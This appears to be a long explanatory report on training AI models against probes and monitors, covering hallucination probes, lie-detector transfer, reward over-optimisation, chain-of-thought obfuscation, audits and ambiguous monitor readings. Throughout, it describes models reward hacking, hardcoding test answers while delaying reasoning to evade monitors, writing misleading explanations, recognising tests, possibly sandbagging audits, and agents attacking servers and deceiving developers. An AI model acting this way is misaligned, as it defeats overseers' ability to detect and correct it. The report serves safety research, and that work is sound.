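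Gemma first answered questions from a collection of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in the answers and used web search to decide which were unsupported. These judgements became the labels for two probes, one that locates claims in the text and one that estimates the probability that a claim is made up.

Suppose Gemma writes that a scientist was born in 1912, when the correct year is 1921. If the second probe gives the claim a high enough score, the system opens a separate conversation and prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim. A good retraction identifies the doubtful claim, and a good correction also supplies the right year. These are different skills, so Prasad and colleagues fitted a separate probe to score each, again with labels from Gemini.

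To compute the reward, they fed Gemma's response to a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probe to that copy's activations. Because the copy does not change during reinforcement learning, the model being trained cannot raise its reward simply by shifting its own activations. They then multiplied the probe's score by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for readability and one for staying on topic. Training ran for 360 steps, with a target of three corrections for every two retractions.

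The two extra ratings are there because a probe fitted to one property does not reward anything else. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to be safer or more honest without such ratings, using only probes and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. One model had stopped refusing harmful requests. After training against a probe for harmfulness, it answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The answer was harmless, but a plain refusal would have been better. Many of the trained models' other answers to harmful requests were garbled. Training for honesty worked better, raising one model's score on MASK from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 when the researchers kept refitting the probes as the model changed.

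### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 made-up claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

- **10 fewer from training.** The trained policy made fewer false claims even without the probes watching its answers.
- **35 fewer from corrections in the text.** When the system inserted a correction or retraction into an answer, the model wrote the rest of it more carefully.
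- **13 fewer from direct repairs.** The model resolved some of the remaining false claims by correcting or retracting them.

Only the first of these remains if a developer releases the trained model without the probes. The other two also require extra computation, since the system generated 32 candidate responses to each suspicious claim and used the probes to choose the best. When Prasad and colleagues attached the monitoring system to the original model, without any reinforcement learning, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using the probes while the model writes, rather than as a training signal.

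The improvement doesn't seem to come from evasive writing. The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, or 59.1 with corrections in the text, compared with 63.6 for the original model. In 1,000 comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time, so general quality hardly changed.

The probes missed many errors. In the complete system, they caught 56% of the policy's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were made up. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and failed to deal with the other 42%.

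The clearest advantage is cost, since scoring a correction or retraction with the probes was about 90 times cheaper than asking Gemini. Prasad and colleagues spent roughly $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064. A developer still has to pay once for the Gemini judgements used to fit the probes, but saves more the longer training runs.

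The researchers also had Gemma rate 256 of its responses to each suspicious claim on a scale of 1 to 10, and kept the one with the highest rating. Choosing by probe score instead raised the success rate by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations apparently contain information about which responses are good that the model doesn't use when asked for a rating. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma hadn't been trained to rate responses.

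Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same instructions as when it labelled the training data. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes would learn to accept it too, and the evaluation would count it as correct. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which would catch some of these errors but not false claims that people also find convincing.

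### Can a probe judge what its labellers could not?

SOLiD's labels came from trusted labellers who recognise lies, and Goodfire's came from a model with web access. The probes made it practical to apply these judgements to every answer, which is valuable when good labels exist but are scarce. For a task that nobody can evaluate, there would be no such labels, so the developer would have to train the probe on easier cases and rely on it working on harder ones, as in easy-to-hard generalisation.

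Transfer can fail even between similar tasks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also tried to stop a model from making up facts, this time in short biographies. Their reward included points for detail, which encouraged the model to invent facts. A probe they fitted to other data caught 68% of the bad cases there, but only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during training. Their best probe set-up reduced the hallucination rate by 9 percentage points, while the best language-model judge reduced it by 86. The probe's detection rate may have fallen partly because the policy learned to avoid it. Goodfire's results probably also differed because Goodfire fitted its probes to Gemma's own answers to the same kinds of question.

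Lie detectors can also fail on kinds of lies they were not fitted to. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes fitted to any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on statements by a model playing a dishonest person, from whom a user would expect falsehoods. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be almost perfect on the kind of data it was fitted to and worse than guessing on another. In its example, only a probe fitted to the same benchmark could detect a set of lies about hazardous knowledge. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate detectors for particular kinds of deception, but this requires a developer to know which kinds to expect.

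One cause is that truth usually coincides with other properties in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated them in a series of tests. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false answer as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to detect instruction-following instead of truth will score the false answer as more truthful. Another test made false answers more probable than true ones, and a third gave the model a character who privately holds a false belief. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. Many also failed on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther.

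A simple probe passed all three tests once its training data included true answers that break an instruction. This is encouraging for known confusions, but a developer has to think of a confusion before collecting data to remove it.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a probe can generalise beyond its labels. The researchers collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, chosen to cover many kinds of falsehood. A reader could identify nearly all the falsehoods, because they contradicted the conversation or a well-known fact. The researchers then tested probes on statements whose truth a reader could not judge from the text. They trained two models to have different hidden goals and had both deny the same goal, so the denial was a lie for one model and true for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the most flexible probe caught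 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%, and its AUROC was 0.995.

No one could have matched this by reading the denials alone. The probe learned from falsehoods that people could label and still worked on ones they could not. Supervising tasks that people cannot evaluate requires this kind of transfer. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the improvement seems to come from the larger and more varied dataset or the more flexible probe. As the researchers added training data, performance also improved on a separate test in which AI agents secretly pursued a second task.

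On that test, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The text monitors had no access to the agents' reasoning or system prompts, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The researchers had also instilled the hidden goals deliberately, and a model may represent such a goal more clearly than one that emerged by accident. The probes were used here to detect goals in finished models, and using them to reward a model would be a harder test.

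Even if these probes transferred perfectly, they would miss some errors, because they detect only statements that the model itself represents as false. If the report-writing model recognises the flaw in its statistical step, a lie detector could flag the report even though none of the judges can follow the statistics. If the model has made an honest mistake, there is no lie to detect, and the report will pass.

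## Deciding which monitors to train against and which to hold back

A probe or a reasoning monitor can work well on a finished model but lose much of its usefulness once training rewards the model for satisfying it. Developers with several monitors have to decide which to use in training and which to keep for checking the result. The choice depends on how well each monitor keeps working when the model is trained against it, and on how many training runs the developers can discard.

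### When a higher score stops meaning a better model

Optimising an imperfect score typically improves true quality at first but eventually reduces it, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

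One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far this moves the answers from the policy's usual ones by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. The true reward, counted from the starting policy's average, followed the curve

R = d(a − b × d),

where a reflects the early gains and b how quickly the reward model's errors take over. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. These values are only illustrative. Picking the best of 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a d of about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, and follows a different curve, d(a − b log d).

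Random errors alone would not usually produce this decline. If the score were the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance, and both were normally distributed, each extra point of score would still bring half a point of true reward on average. A falling true reward suggests errors with more structure, such as a blind spot that all the judges share.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

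√min(log M, K).

While K is below log M, optimising harder helps. Once K passes log M, the data cannot support any further improvement, and more optimisation risks doing harm. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3, which for best-of-n sampling means choosing from ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward closely followed √log M, which grows by only about 40% over that range. Adding data therefore makes a reward model more resistant to optimisation, but only slowly. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and used the gold model's scores to find each peak. A developer without a gold model would know how K should grow with the data, but not what value to give it.

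True quality does not always rise and then fall as a score is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always one point too high still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no damage. In other cases, true quality may never improve. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose reward favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero.

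Accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't show which signal will remain most reliable during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring consistently beat those that don't on validation tests, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when a policy trains against them.

### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

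Monitors also give imperfect scores. OpenAI found that training a model under strong pressure from a monitor that reads its chain of thought can remove the signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. In other experiments, reasoning stayed readable under such pressure. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting, before training begins, which of these outcomes will occur.

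They split the reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the text of the reasoning. The output reward favours whatever computation leads to a high-scoring answer, while the reasoning reward affects only what the model writes in its reasoning. They assume that models start out reasoning openly, and ask whether a model can earn both rewards and still accurately describe what it is doing. The table applies this to a model that earns its output reward by writing programs that pass a set of tests.

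| Relation | Reward for the reasoning | Why | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Credit for logically sound steps | Better reasoning also leads to better programs | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Credit for writing in capital letters | The model can describe any strategy in capitals | None |
| In conflict | Penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating passes the tests | An honest description of the winning strategy loses reward | Gets worse |

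The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and writing code that contained a backdoor. Monitors became much less able to follow the reasoning when the rewards conflicted, but remained effective when the rewards were orthogonal or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage. Both tasks were artificial, and the framework mainly covers tasks that the model needs written reasoning to complete.

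The category depends on the pair of rewards, so the same penalty can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. If developers repair the tests so that cheating no longer passes, a penalty for mentioning cheating no longer conflicts with the output reward. This is harder to arrange for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Suppose the judges of the experiment reports prefer a confident report with a hidden flaw. Penalising the model when its reasoning mentions the flaw would then put the two rewards in conflict, but a developer who didn't know about the judges' preference might think the rewards were aligned.

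### Rewarding outputs alone can change the reasoning

A developer might reward only the final output and leave the reasoning for a monitor to read, as OpenAI had proposed. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Drori, Marks and colleagues showed that this can fail. They rewarded models for correct answers and penalised outputs that showed a certain property, such as mentioning a hint. Although they never trained on the reasoning, a monitor found the property there less often too. The models still relied on the behaviour, because the tasks required it.

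They identify two causes and propose a remedy for each:

- **Shared weights.** The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so what it learns about one can carry over to the other. Under the remedy, called mind and face, one model writes the reasoning and a separate model writes the output.
- **Shared credit.** The reasoning comes first and influences the output, so training also reinforces reasoning that tends to precede an acceptable-looking output. Reward targeting removes this part of the training update.

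Using both remedies together eliminated the problem in a computer-terminal task without lowering the reward much. In an algebra task, the combination brought back most of the missing reasoning. In the third task, which involved questions with hints, the reasoning stayed about as easy to monitor as it was without the penalty, but the training reward fell close to zero, so the models had largely failed to learn what the developers wanted.

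The experiments used models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and every task required the behaviour that the penalty discouraged. Ordinary output training may do less damage where the task and the penalty do not conflict. But since the effect appeared in all three tasks without tuning, Drori and colleagues recommend that developers check whether their current training methods already cause it. They also ask developers who cite readable reasoning as evidence of safety to explain how they prevented the effect.

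### Training a model to reason more informatively

Developers can also train for monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. Directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy has brought limited and inconsistent gains, and that monitor can then no longer be held back as an independent check. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict, which requires neither a monitor nor labels of good or bad behaviour.

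The model attempts each prompt several times. For each output, the method asks how probable the model would find it after the reasoning that came with it, and after the reasoning from every attempt on the same prompt. The reward is

[log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | reasoning) over all attempts)] / length of the output.

Suppose there are four attempts, and one attempt's output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning is so generic that the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero.

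The method caps the highest rewards so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how much training can change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without that limit, a model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words meanings that no monitor would recognise.

Anwar and colleagues first tried this on models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. One was a coding model affected by earlier training against a monitor. Another was a customer-support model that had read documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that would look for such concealment, and had learned from them to deny defects.

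| Model | Misbehaviour before → after | Share the monitor caught before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| Customer support | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

In the coding task, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cases. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone was much less effective, because the monitor then caught only 3.9% of cheating.

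A third model had learned to keep its reasoning short to save computation. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the savings, but it recovered only 24% on competition mathematics. The method also helped when a model's reasoning was undamaged. On three safety benchmarks, it made one monitor 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether an answer would be safe. This accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe ones.

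Because this training doesn't use a monitor, developers can still use one as an independent check. But even when the reasoning contains the necessary information, it may be hard to read, and a monitor may misinterpret it. Anwar and colleagues also don't settle how much of the gains would remain after further training or if a model adapted to evade monitoring.

### Training against a detector or validating with it

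A developer can use a detector's output to change a model's weights during training, or only to decide whether to keep the finished model. Matt MacDermott argued in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that these two uses have quite different effects.

Suppose half of all training runs produce a bad model, and a detector catches 90% of the bad models and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If the developer uses the detector only for validation, 5% of all runs produce a bad model that passes and 47.5% produce a good model that passes, so about 10% of the passing models are bad.

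Now suppose the developer also trains against the detector, and this cuts its catch rate to 20% without making bad models rarer. Then 40% of all runs produce a bad model that passes, and about 46% of the passing models are bad, so the detector is almost useless.

Training might also make bad runs rarer, however. The essay *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses Bayes' rule to show how the two effects trade off:

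odds that a passing model is good = odds that any model is good × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models).

Training against a detector lowers the second factor but may raise the first. The table continues the example, with the detector flagging 5% of good models in every case.

| Use of the detector | Bad runs | Catch rate | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation only | 50% | 90% | 10% |
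| Training and validation | 50% | 20% | 46% |
| Training and validation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Training and validation | 10% | 20% | 9% |

Training would have to reduce bad runs from 50% to about 11% to match validation alone. At that point, training would also save money, because nearly all runs would pass, while validation alone takes about two runs per passing model. But developers cannot directly observe the share of bad runs or the new catch rate. In all three cases, they would see more models pass after training against the detector, whether or not the models had improved.

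Validation has its own weakness, because training runs are not independent. Suppose half of all training methods always produce good models and the other half always produce bad ones. A developer who picks one method and repeats it until a run passes will end up with a bad model half the time, as if there were no detector. Switching to a new method after every failure reduces this to about 10%. Failures are therefore most useful as evidence against the method, as the reply to MacDermott also stresses.

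Developers who repeatedly validate models and adjust their methods until the models pass may also end up with a method that produces faults the detector misses. MacDermott accepts this, but notes that overfitting to validation data is usually a much smaller problem in machine learning than overfitting to training data. His argument also requires a reasonable share of training runs to produce good models. If only 1% of runs did, and good models were only twice as likely as bad ones to pass, about 2% of passing models would be good.

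### The dispute over training on reasoning and internals

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train on a model's final output, and never on its reasoning or on what interpretability tools find inside it, because they need those tools to discover misbehaviour.

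The rule would be hard to follow. OpenAI found that a small amount of training against a reasoning monitor produced a more capable agent with no extra cheating, and that the harm appeared only later, so a developer might see the early gain and continue. Mowshowitz thinks the rule also covers indirect pressure. If developers fix only the faulty tests that a monitor helps them find, they may favour forms of cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI raised the same concern but had found no evidence of this effect.

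Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He wants to know how much damage these methods do, and whether a new probe would still work after training against an old one. He doesn't claim that companies should already use the methods in their most capable models.

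Nanda expects the damage to depend on the method. Training tends to take the easiest route to a high score, so a probe may be enough to steer a model towards good behaviour if that behaviour also scores well on the task. He is more worried about refitting the probe throughout training, which probably makes the training more effective but may leave the model with internal states that no simple probe can read.

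Experiments so far don't support a simple rule. According to *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), training against deception probes in a realistic coding environment left some models honest and others deceptive in ways the probes missed. Cundy and Gleave's results depended on the detector's accuracy. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts, models trained with one form of reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, but less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model had a similar benefit.

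Combining monitors may also help. Anthropic rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for putting hidden flaws in code. When the model trained against one monitor of its output and another of its reasoning at once, it could not use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the reasoning monitor. It is unclear whether this would hold for more capable models.

In a comment on Nanda's essay, the researcher Bronson Schoen argues that the central issue is having a detector that developers have not used in training. If developers train on outputs, they can still check the reasoning, and if the reasoning becomes unreliable, they can still check the internals. Once they have trained on the internals, they have nothing left to check. Nanda replies that developers can check internals in more than one way, since a different kind of probe may work where one has failed. The disagreement depends largely on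 whether different detectors of internal states fail together, which experiments can test. Schoen also worries that companies will use a method unless someone has already shown it to be harmful, and would put the burden of proof on the developer. This is a strong argument for not using methods that train on internals in the most capable models for now, but it is also a reason to do Nanda's research.

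### Choosing signals for each stage of training

A developer who has to train a model now can still make some reasonable choices.

| Kind of signal | Use in training | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and judgements of outputs | Use these as the main signal, after repairing known flaws | New tests and a different judge |
| Reasoning | Avoid penalties that conflict with the output reward, and consider training for monitorability | A monitor that looks for misbehaviour |
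| Internal states | Use a probe only to choose which answers get better labels, as SOLiD does, or score a frozen copy of the model | A different kind of detector, which nobody has used in training |

Signals that reward good behaviour may be most useful early in training. The reply to MacDermott suggests that a weak model is less able to fake a test, and that the values it acquires then may persist as it becomes more capable. Discarding models that fail an early test could also be better than testing only at the end, and it wastes less computation. This remains a hypothesis, and if the values do not persist, training on the test early would weaken the test without lasting benefit.

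When a monitor detects misbehaviour later in training, developers can remove the flaw in the task that rewarded it, or discard the affected example, instead of penalising the model. They can also work out which general principle the model broke and train it on good examples of that principle, much as Anthropic did with advice on ethical dilemmas. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that these responses are less likely than a penalty to teach the model to hide misbehaviour, though all of them still use information from the monitor. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers asked models about their motives and penalised them based on their answers. They found that this was "effective but can teach models to lie".

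The monitor that developers hold back should make different mistakes from the ones they train against. Two probes that differ only in their random starting values may miss nearly all the same misbehaviour, so holding one back would offer little protection. Developers can measure this overlap on a model with a known fault. They train against one monitor, then check how much worse the others become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. If they all get worse, none can serve as an independent check on the others.

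Repeated validation against a held-out monitor gradually makes it less reliable too, so it makes sense to use some monitors for routine checks and save at least one, along with any independent audit, for the final candidate.

A developer who can do only one large training run gains less from validation, since there may be no second model to choose. In that case, using a good signal in training could be worth making it less useful as a test. But a held-out monitor would still be useful, because if the developer learns that the only model has failed, they can decide not to release it.

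## Checking whether a signal tracks the intended behaviour

If a held-out monitor flags nothing, either the model is sound or the monitor has missed a problem. On tasks that people cannot evaluate, developers cannot tell which, because they have no correct answers to check against. A high PGR on a test bed shows that a method did well on tasks with known answers, but the same method can fail on other tasks even as the reward rises, reviewers approve the answers and monitors flag nothing, all of which would also happen if the signal were good.

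Canavan and colleagues warn of such silent failures when discussing their stress tests. Their example is an unsupervised method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Developers can't test this detector on real cases, because nobody has noticed any. If it reports no offences, there may be none, or it may be unable to detect them, and the developers might not find out which until after a catastrophe.

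Developers can't safely wait for later events to expose such mistakes, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as behavioural tests, probes and experiments on weaker models, to infer how a model would behave. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal.

### Expensive spot checks

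The most direct check is to have the best available people examine a random sample of outputs for much longer than ordinary judges could. Statisticians might spend several days on each sampled experiment report, rerunning the analysis from the raw data.

If the developers audit 300 reports and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This is because the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰ if a share p of all reports is wrong, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For any sample of more than a few dozen, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean audits, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits.

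This assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch a share s, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − s × p)³⁰⁰, and the limit rises to about 1% divided by s. The limit is 2% if they miss half of all errors and 10% if they miss nine in ten. For errors they cannot see at all, s is zero and the audit gives no limit, however many reports they read. A policy trained on human approval tends to make the errors that people miss, so s may be lowest for the errors that remain.

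Developers can estimate s by planting errors. If the auditors find 20 of 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 36%, and the limit on the error rate becomes about 2.8%. But the estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones, which somebody had to think of. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more demanding exercise, in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This would at least produce a catalogue of errors that get past review.

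Even a reliable audit covers only the kinds of task in the sample and the version of the model that produced it. If a model writes a million reports, an error rate just under 1% means almost 10,000 bad ones. If one report in 10,000 contains a disastrous error, a sample of 300 will include such a report only 3% of the time. Repeating the audit until a model passes makes the audit weaker still. If ten successive versions each have a true error rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have no errors in its sample of 300.

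Auditors can also dismiss an error that another check has already caught. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for cheating. An automated grader marked some attempts as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, which hid what the solutions did. An audit that relied on the explanations would have recorded those attempts as honest.

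### Why a quiet monitor can be misleading

A monitor can check every output, so it avoids the problem of small samples. But once developers train a model against the monitor, a low reading could mean either that the model has stopped misbehaving or that it has learned to evade the monitor.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, produced both outcomes with the same monitors and settings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about short programming problems and then write a program. They rewarded the model for passing the one test included in each prompt and kept two more tests per problem hidden. The easiest way to cheat was hardcoding, which means writing a program that just returns the answer the visible test expects.

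The hidden tests let the researchers sort the outputs into three groups. Programs that passed all the tests counted as honest, while those that passed the visible test but failed a hidden test counted as cheating. The rest failed the visible test, so they earned no reward for solving the problem.

Two of the monitors were based on the assumption that a cheating model can reach its answer early because it doesn't have to work the problem out. They cut the reasoning short, made the model answer immediately, and measured how often this early answer matched the final one. One monitor did this at five points in the reasoning, and the other only at the quarter mark. The third was a probe on the model's activations. All three had passed a check on existing outputs, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. A language-model judge scored 0.505, about the same as guessing, and Zhou and Tao left it out of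 the training runs.

Three models were trained with each monitor, differing only in random seed, and 128 outputs from each finished model were examined. The table covers the two monitors that cut the reasoning short.

| Monitor | Run | Median score | Cheating | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts | 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
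| One cut | 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cut | 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

Without a monitor, the model cheated 98.4% of the time and its median score on the five-cut measure was 1. With a monitor, the median was 0 at cheating rates from 9.4% to 93.8%, so a developer could not tell from the fall in the median whether the monitor had worked. The average score was no better as a guide. With the one-cut monitor, it was lowest, at 0.02, in the run that cheated most, and 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two.

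The models that cheated most had learned to delay their answer. In the second run with five cuts, all 128 outputs opened with a sentence about reading the test cases carefully. Generic planning like this filled the early part of the reasoning, so the monitor found no answer there, and the model hardcoded the expected result afterwards. Training always pushed towards later answers because the penalty applied only to outputs that settled on an answer earlier than the others for the same problem.

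The models in the three runs with less cheating were not simply failing at the task. Between 70% and 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, and most of the failures that Zhou and Tao checked by hand were genuine attempts with mistakes. They call these runs "mixed" because all three models still cheated, and they don't claim that the monitor brought the cheating under control.

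The probe failed for a simpler reason. The researchers had validated it at the end of the program, but the training code applied it after an added exchange in which the model said it had answered truthfully. At that position, the probe's score was almost zero from the first recorded step, and all three models cheated more than 95% of the time. Running some known cheating programs through the training set-up would have shown that the probe could no longer detect them.

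Three runs per monitor show that the same monitor reading can accompany very different behaviour, but they are too few to show how often this happens. The model was also small, and cheating was unusually easy early on. A more serious problem for other tasks is that only the hidden tests distinguished the good runs from the bad ones, and nobody can write such tests for a research judgement that people cannot evaluate.

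### Fewer flags on GPT-6 Astra

The same ambiguity affects the evidence about models in wide use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that monitorability fell. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

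If we ignore false alarms, the rate of flags is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share of cases the monitor catches. Suppose the older model misbehaves on 1% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of these cases. The monitor then raises eight flags per 1,000 tasks. If it raises only four for the newer model, that model may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave just as often while the monitor catches only 40% of cases.

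OpenAI reports no evidence that the catch rate fell that far. Its internal monitors check the agents' actions as well as their reasoning, and Astra did better in separate tests of whether it respects security restrictions. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from experiments that instructed it to do so. Still, a fall in the number of flags is hard to interpret without the catch rate for each model. Developers can estimate that rate by giving the monitor examples of known misbehaviour from both models, though this has the same limitation as planting errors in an audit.

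### Layers of measurement

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. The monitoring approach also includes deployment simulation, which estimates before release how a model would behave in use. The coding tasks in the Astra comparison are one example. The table shows what conclusions a good result from each kind of check would support.

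| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluations | The model rarely shows known faults in the tested situations | New kinds of fault, and different behaviour outside tests |
| Monitoring of training and internal use | The monitor finds few problems in real work | Problems that the monitor misses |
| Deployment simulation | The model rarely gets flagged on tasks like those in the simulation | New uses, and problems that the monitor misses |
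| Adversarial auditing | Investigators with certain tools and a certain amount of time found no serious fault | Faults that need more time or different tools to find |

Using several layers makes sense because each can catch faults that another misses, but their results can conflict, as they did for Astra in September 2026. OpenAI had built a test that recreated the conditions of an incident that summer, in which hundreds of its agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The test tempted Astra to cheat on hard problems, and Astra cheated 0.0% of the time. But according to the news site Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute built its own simulation of that summer's incidents and saw Astra write malicious code for an outside software project and invent identities to deceive the project's developers. Astra sometimes did this despite explicit instructions not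 to use the internet.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, found the near-zero scores discouraging. He thought they looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI fixing particular symptoms and leaving the underlying tendency in place. A narrow fix could produce a zero on a test modelled on a known incident just as easily as a real improvement could, because both would remove the behaviour that developers had already seen. The institute's result gives Greenblatt's view some support because it came from a different environment.

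When a test was built also matters, because developers cannot have adjusted training to pass a test built afterwards. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which evaluations it had built after training and how the cheating test related to training. The revised card also states that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

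Adversarial auditors can look for faults that no fixed test covers, but a capable model may deliberately underperform during the audit. OpenAI, as quoted by Transformer, says that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A clean audit would then be weak evidence about any ability or tendency the model could hide by underperforming.

### When models recognise a test

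The institute noted that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, so it might have behaved better in a real setting. This is only slightly reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly decided that parts of their environment were simulated and then took unauthorised actions in the real world.

Developers usually worry about the opposite case, a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, because the model recognised tests so often.

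Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is good if bad models sometimes recognise the test. Suppose a good model passes 99% of the time, while a bad one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 95% of the time if it does. If bad models never recognise the test, then by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds that the model is good by 0.99/0.20, or about 5. If they recognise it in 80% of runs, they pass 80% of the time overall, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Developers could ignore the runs in which the model mentions a test, but Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may recognise tests without mentioning them.

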